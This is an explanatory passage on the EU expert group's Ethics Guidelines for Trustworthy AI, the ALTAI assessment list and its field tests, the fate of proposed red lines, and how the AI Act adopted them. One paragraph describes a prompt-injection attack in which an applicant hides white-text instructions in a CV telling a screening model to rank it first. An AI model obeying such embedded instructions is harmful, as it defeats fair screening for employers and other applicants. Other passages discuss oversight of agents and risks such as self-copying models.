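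*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the expert group's (AI HLEG) website for the revised list, reports that the feedback pointed to four areas for improvement: feasibility, content, structure, and the list's relation to existing rules and best practices. The European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) concluded from the pilot that existing law already reflected several requirements, but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. That finding mattered more for future legislation than for the list. The pilot was a good way to find confusing questions, but since the participants were volunteers commenting on a questionnaire, it couldn't show whether answering the questions improved anyone's AI system.

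On 17 July 2020 the group presented the revised list, known as ALTAI, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. It is shorter and clearer, lets users skip questions that earlier answers have made irrelevant, and separates legal obligations from recommendations. The group also cut adjectives that were open to interpretation, such as "adequate" in the 2019 question about a working definition of fairness. This makes the question easier to answer, but it also removes the only hint that a definition might not be good enough.

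Other changes require more work from the user. A new question is whether the organisation consulted affected communities about the right definition of fairness. In the CV example, women with career breaks could have pointed out the problem with the "qualified" label. Effects on work and skills have their own section, which includes a question on whether the employer informed and consulted workers and their representatives beforehand. An organisation should also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before starting on ALTAI. The first sample question in AI HLEG's *Fundamental Rights* is whether the system might discriminate on grounds such as sex, so the employer should have looked for the gap before it reached the fairness section.

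The web version of ALTAI turns an organisation's answers into a chart with a score for each requirement and a list of recommendations. AI HLEG's *How to complete ALTAI* advises organisations to use a mixed team, including data scientists, lawyers, buyers and front-line staff. The group does not guarantee that a system assessed with the tool meets the requirements. The results are confidential, which may encourage honest answers but means that customers and regulators cannot see them or rely on them.

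### What happened when people used it

*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) is a favourable case study in which eight researchers and engineers applied ALTAI to SMIRK, a driver-assistance system under development. Two drafted the assessment, two refined it from an ethical perspective, and four checked it from an industrial one. The team was close to the mixed one that the group recommends, and its members worked from the project's own documentation. They found the list largely applicable, although they could disregard parts of the sections on human agency and transparency.

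*ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* reports that in SHAPES, a European project on technology for older people, a single leader completed the tool for each pilot because that person was taken to represent everyone involved. This is convenient, but one person's answers can't reveal disagreements between participants, such as a nurse and a programmer.

*Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research* (Stahl and Leach, 2022) reports on an ALTAI-based survey of the Human Brain Project, a ten-year EU research programme with more than 500 staff. Of the 115 respondents whose answers were analysed, 75 said that they did not work with AI. Another 26 said that their system was not "significant" (designed to interact with people in ways that may affect them or society), so only 14 went on to the ethical questions. Respondents had to judge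 for themselves whether their work needed scrutiny, and many were unsure whether it counted as AI.

Six of the 14 reported a human in the loop, three a human on the loop and three a human in command, and two described their systems as self-learning or autonomous. Eight thought that low accuracy could have negative consequences. Four acknowledged possible bias or a lack of diversity in their training data, but one replied that the bias was only geographical and so raised no issue of discrimination. Another respondent, when asked how ethics had entered the development of the system, wrote, "We are training a feed-forward neuronal network. No ethical concerns".

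Stahl and Leach conclude that ALTAI helps people identify possible problems but does much less to help solve them. A researcher who has made a system explainable still can't tell from the list whether the system is explainable enough. Their sample is tiny, they changed some questions, and they surveyed individuals instead of teams. The study is therefore better evidence of how people misread such questions than of how often they misread them.

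*Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, 2026) is the clearest test of the scores. Three researchers, with expertise in human-computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, each assessed the same product recommender on a Norwegian marketplace for used goods. Two employees of the company made a fourth assessment together. Although the researchers had agreed on the scope and practised on one section together, the scores for transparency ranged from zero, from one researcher, to about 4, from the employees. Technical robustness scored low in all four assessments.

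Part of the spread came from missing information. The company had bought the recommender, and its senior staff couldn't answer several questions about how it worked. The tool has no "don't know" option, so the researchers had to guess. Better documentation would reduce this problem but wouldn't remove differences in values, since two fully informed people can still disagree about fairness. With one system and four assessments, Tokas and colleagues can't separate the two causes. They recommend treating the chart as a basis for discussion, not as a measurement, and the results support this, since a company's ALTAI score would mostly reflect who filled in the form.

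The company found the exercise "very little useful" for judging the recommender, because many questions seemed to assume that a firm develops its own algorithms. The advice was also generic, and a recommendation to install a stop button made little sense for an online shop. *E-LENS* (2025) also reports that ALTAI lacks actionable recommendations for industry. Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues are less critical in *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*. Drawing on their work with AI teams, they consider ALTAI suitable as the core of an ethics assessment, provided that other tools supplement it.

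### General-purpose models and agents

The Norwegian company's technical lead said it had "bought standard off-the-shelf products" and had not developed a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model that other firms build on. Companies that add a language model to their services are usually in the same position. The group wanted testing to cover pre-trained models as well as the finished system, but a customer who can't see the training data can test only the model's behaviour.

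Reproducibility is harder to achieve with such models. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and its supplier may update it without involving the customer. If the employer in the CV example used one, the same CV might succeed one day and fail the next. The employer can still meet much of the requirement by recording the model version, the instructions and each output, and running every test many times. It could then report, for example, that a CV succeeds in 13 of 20 runs. That would be accurate, but an applicant rejected in one of the other seven runs could fairly ask why chance had decided her case.

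Language models are also open to an attack that doesn't fit well with the group's examples, such as poisoning the training data, stealing the model or breaking into a server. An applicant can use white text to hide an instruction in a CV for the model to rank it first. The more general wording about people who interfere with a system covers this attack, so an employer that tested only for the listed attacks would not test for everything the requirement demands.

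Human oversight is harder with agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. Suppose the employer's agent reads CVs, searches the web, books interviews and writes to applicants, taking several hundred steps a day. With a human in the loop at every step, the agent would save little work, and the person would soon approve steps without reading them. Having a human on the loop to monitor the agent is more realistic, but under the group's rule this requires more testing, and an agent that can do many different tasks is much harder to test than software that only blocks payments. As the human in command, the employer can make up for some of this by limiting what the agent may do. For example, it could let the agent book interviews freely but require a person to approve every rejection.

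The stop button, which made no sense for the online shop, is useful here, but only with a fallback plan. If someone stops the agent after it has wrongly sent 200 rejections, the employer still has to find those applicants, tell them about the mistake and reconsider them.

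## Red lines, voluntary status and the later law

The seven requirements concern how an organisation builds and runs an AI system. They include no red lines, which are uses of AI that no benefit can justify, although the expert group had planned to name several. According to Klöver and Fanta's article *No red lines*, published in English by AlgorithmWatch, Metzinger and another member, Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the fashion retailer Zalando, had the job of drafting them. After several workshops, the two proposed red lines against research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring of the kind found in China, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are.

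### From red lines to critical concerns

Klöver and Fanta report that industry members pushed to delete the term "red lines". Neither that term nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text, which keeps the four subjects as "critical concerns".

The public never saw the stronger version. The draft that the group released in December 2018 already used the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", above a note that members had not agreed on how far these areas raise concerns. The biggest change came before that draft, so comparing it with the final text does not reveal that change. Between the draft and the final text, some of the wording became stronger and some became weaker.

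The guidelines weakened most between the draft and the final text on the scoring of citizens. In the draft's chapter on fundamental rights, the High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". The group removed that sentence from the final text and wrote instead that scoring "should only be used if there is a clear justification" and if the measures are proportionate and fair.

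A city might give every resident a reliability score, based on parking fines, late library books and volunteering, and use it to allocate nursery places. The draft's sentence would rule this out. Under the final wording, the city could argue that places are scarce and that reliable families make better use of them, and parents would have to show that the scheme is unfair or disproportionate. They would probably win, but parents in another city would have to argue the case again.

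The draft's sentence was too broad, though, because it also covered school grades and drivers' penalty points, which are both systematic scoring by government. The draft contradicted itself by accepting such scoring a few pages later. The group could have solved this by narrowing the red line to general scores for someone's "moral personality", a practice it singled out in both versions. It chose a condition instead, although it extended the concern about such scores to private companies.

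The final text is stricter than the draft on automatic identification. The draft allowed it on the grounds of either existing law or "the protection of core values", and almost any police force could claim to be protecting core values. The final version allows only existing law as grounds. On covert AI, the group kept a nearly unconditional rule that people should always know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. The draft mentions a human voice altered by software as a hard case.

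The Guidelines come closest to drawing a red line on autonomous weapons. The group backed a European Parliament resolution of September 2018 that called for a common, legally binding position on them. The group had also said in the draft that such weapons could reduce collateral damage, for example by selectively saving children.

### The dispute over long-term risks

The draft included a fifth concern, about risks the group itself called speculative. Its examples were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that form their own moral judgements and act on them) and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. Conscious machines might suffer in large numbers. Artificial moral agents might make it unclear which human is responsible. A self-improving system might lose even values that its designers had built in carefully.

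The argument for including these risks was that a large enough harm deserves attention even if it is very unlikely. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100 million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. The argument's weak point is that nobody could estimate the probability in 2018. The draft acknowledged that no scientific method can compute the probability of some rare events, and recommended only that people keep these areas in view and invest in reducing the uncertainty.

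Some members still objected. According to Klöver and Fanta, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. A short paragraph of the section survives, although Klöver and Fanta report that the whole section disappeared. In it, the group asked for regular assessments of long-term concerns. The group moved the examples to a footnote, where it wrote that some people count artificial general intelligence, artificial consciousness, moral agents, super-intelligence and transformative AI among these concerns, while many others consider them unrealistic.

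In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment. He had helped Metzinger with passages that the group did not use. Smuha describes a narrower disagreement, in which most members accepted that long-term risks need assessment but argued about whether general intelligence and moral agents belonged among them.

The surviving paragraph starts from the premise that AI is "still domain-specific" and needs trained scientists and engineers to specify its targets precisely. That was a fair description in 2019, when a program that played Go could not translate text. By December 2026 it is false, because one model can write software, prove theorems, summarise contracts and operate a computer, and people with no technical training can give it goals in ordinary sentences. AI companies also use their models to help develop the next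 ones. This is much closer to the unsupervised self-improvement that the draft described than anything in 2019 was, though it is not the same thing.

Researchers still have no accepted theory of consciousness, so the concern about conscious AI is about as uncertain as it was. Some models refuse requests on moral grounds, which resembles the draft's definition of a moral agent, though the judgement arguably belongs to the developers who trained them. Dignum and Floridi reasonably argued that practical guidelines for banks and hospitals were the wrong place for such questions. But the footnote's "unrealistic" was a poor prediction about general intelligence, and an organisation that followed the advice on regular assessments would have found this out.

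### The charge of ethics washing

Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company representatives among the 52 members, or 26 including trade associations. They also counted just four ethicists and ten consumer or civil rights organisations. The software company SAP had three links to the group: an employee, the trade association Digitaleurope, and Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, called the group "too industry-dominated" and noted that it had no academic expert on data protection.

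As part of his charge of ethics washing, Metzinger argued that companies cultivate ethical debate to postpone or prevent legislation, and that politicians sometimes do the same. In the commentary excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he called the ethics debates "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its work on recommendations for new laws in November 2018 because it feared that the guidelines would be late. In their view, this gave the companies more time.

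Smuha, who coordinated the group and so has a stake in the answer, has responded to most of this criticism. She considers complaints about the guidelines' non-binding status misplaced, or at least directed at the wrong body, because the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines. Her reply clears the group of responsibility for that status, but Metzinger's charge also covers the Commission.

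She defends the group's composition by arguing that companies would have to apply the guidelines, and that the consensus rule stopped any one stakeholder group from imposing its views. No member wrote a dissenting opinion. But the consensus rule also made it easier for any group to block the views of others. A red line needed the agreement of nearly everyone, and softer wording was the obvious way to get it. A vote might not have helped, since 26 of the 52 members would have been one short of a majority.

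Her observation that disputes often cut across interest groups fits the dispute over long-term risks, because the two members who reportedly threatened to leave were academics. The deletion of the red lines fits the charge better, but the evidence for industry's role comes mainly from Metzinger and Pachl, who both lost that argument. The head of Digitaleurope, whom Pachl named as a driving force, declined to comment.

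Smuha's best reply concerns the group's second report, its policy and investment recommendations. In it, the same 52 members called for the EU to explore binding regulation of the critical concerns and to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. The group is therefore unlikely to have wanted ethics to replace law. The suspension in November also caused little delay, since the draft had announced the recommendations for May 2019 and the group published them on 26 June.

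Meanwhile, the voluntary approach spread. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published AI principles that 42 countries adopted. The principles use the term "trustworthy AI" and overlap heavily with the guidelines, partly because several people sat on both expert groups. Smuha notes that the OECD principles are more abstract and have no assessment list.

### Which concerns became prohibitions

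Metzinger wrote in April 2019 that, realistically, only the next Commission could draw convincing red lines. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would propose legislation within her first 100 days, but in that time the Commission instead produced a White Paper for consultation. Metzinger and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, another member of the group, attacked it in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They complained that the Commission had not waited for the group's final results, had ignored autonomous weapons, and had used the group's few ethicists as "a fig leaf". They praised its plan to check AI systems before sale but objected to limiting the checks to high-risk sectors.

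The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, contrasts these binding rules with the guidelines and recommendations that most regulators were issuing. Voluntary ethics therefore did not replace law in the EU, which refutes the strongest version of the ethics washing charge. The law might still have come sooner or been stricter without the guidelines.

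The Act's red lines are in Article 5. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices. The four subjects that Metzinger and Bergmann proposed had very different outcomes.

Social scoring is on the list. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban covers scores based on people's social behaviour or personal characteristics over time. It applies if a score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The city's nursery scheme meets the first condition, since late library books have nothing to do with childcare, so parents don't have to argue about proportionality. They would under the second condition, which requires weighing the treatment against the behaviour. The ban is weaker than the draft's "never" but firmer than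 the final guidelines, and it binds companies as well as governments.

On identification, the Act bans the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV to build facial recognition databases. It also bans police from using real-time biometric identification in public spaces, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects of listed serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use first. These rules fall far short of a red line against automated identification, but they stop police from scanning crowds in real time merely as a precaution.

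Article 50 of the Act addresses covert AI by requiring providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Autonomous weapons, the concern on which the group came closest to a red line, fall outside the Act because Article 2 excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

The Act also bans practices beyond the original four. It prohibits using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a particular person will commit a crime. Police may not give a teenager a crime score on that basis, though they may still forecast burglaries street by street. The Act also bans manipulative systems, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A shopping app that targets tired customers could cause too little harm to be banned and still violate the guidelines' principle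 of respect for human autonomy.

The group moved long-term risk scenarios to a footnote in 2019, but five years later the Act covered some of them. Parliament and the member states added a chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's proposal. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Act's examples of these include models that copy themselves or train other models.

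### Which requirements became duties

The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, refer to the guidelines directly. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 7*, the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. High-risk systems include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for these systems. Article 9 requires a risk management process that covers health, safety and fundamental rights, and the other six correspond to the guidelines as follows.

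| Requirement in the guidelines | Duty in Articles 10 to 15 | Missing from these articles |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can oversee, override and stop the system (14) | A person's choice to deal with a human instead |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15) | Little of substance |
| Privacy and data governance | Suitable training and test data (10) | General privacy rules, which data protection law supplies |
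| Transparency | Documentation, logs and instructions for deployers (11 to 13) | Explanations for the people affected, which Article 86 partly supplies |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in the data (10) | Consultation of the people affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | The whole requirement |
| Accountability | Documentation and logs (11 and 12) | Redress |

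The engineering requirements carried over best into the AI Act, because a regulator can inspect a log or a test report but would struggle to decide whether a product had harmed public debate. The Act also made some of the vaguer requests more exact. For example, under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits and stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. If a recruiter approved everything without reading it, that would be evidence against the employer.

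The seven requirements remain voluntary for AI systems that are not high-risk, unless another rule applies. In *Recital 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the legislators call them "seven non-binding ethical principles", which blurs the group's distinction between four principles and seven requirements. Under Article 95, the EU's AI Office and member states should encourage voluntary codes of conduct, which can draw on the guidelines and cover matters such as environmental impact and the participation of affected people. In *Recital 165* (Mishcon de Reya), the legislators also hope that providers of other systems will choose to adopt some or all of the high-risk rules, though providers have little reason to do so unless customers ask for it.

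The European Parliament's negotiating position, which European Sources Online dates to 14 June 2023, went further than the final law. It included a new Article 4a with six general principles for all AI systems, taken almost word for word from the guidelines' seven requirements, with accountability left out. Developers and deployers would have had to make their "best efforts" to follow the principles.

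The proposal was weaker than it looked, because a later paragraph said that ordinary systems could meet the principles through standards and codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations". This left it unclear what companies would have had to do. Still, an article addressed to every operator would have given courts and regulators a stronger legal basis than a recital, which cannot create a duty by itself. The compromise that negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached in December 2023 left out the article, and the principles ended up in recital 27.

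### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
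| Most other rules, including disclosure of chatbots | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |

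The newest ban shows that legislators can add a red line quickly when a harm is obvious. The ban covers systems intended to make such material and systems that foreseeably produce it because the provider failed to install reasonable safeguards. The Commission counts nine prohibitions, but an independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, counts ten because it treats this ban as two. Providers of generative systems that were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable way.

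The delay for high-risk AI systems did not exempt companies from disclosing chatbots. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased about the delay but still had to tell customers about chatbots from August.

The official reasons for the delay in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) are that technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and bodies that would check compliance. The European standards organisations had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, objects that the EU "only bought (itself) more time" and left the Act's content largely unchanged.

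Metzinger warned about this kind of delay, but it was caused by a missing standard rather than by ethical debate. It also affects the part of the Act that draws most on the guidelines. An employer that screens CVs with AI in December 2026 has to obey data protection and equality law, but neither it nor its supplier has to meet the Act's high-risk rules for another year. Until then, the employer can still choose not to ask many of the group's questions about bias and oversight.
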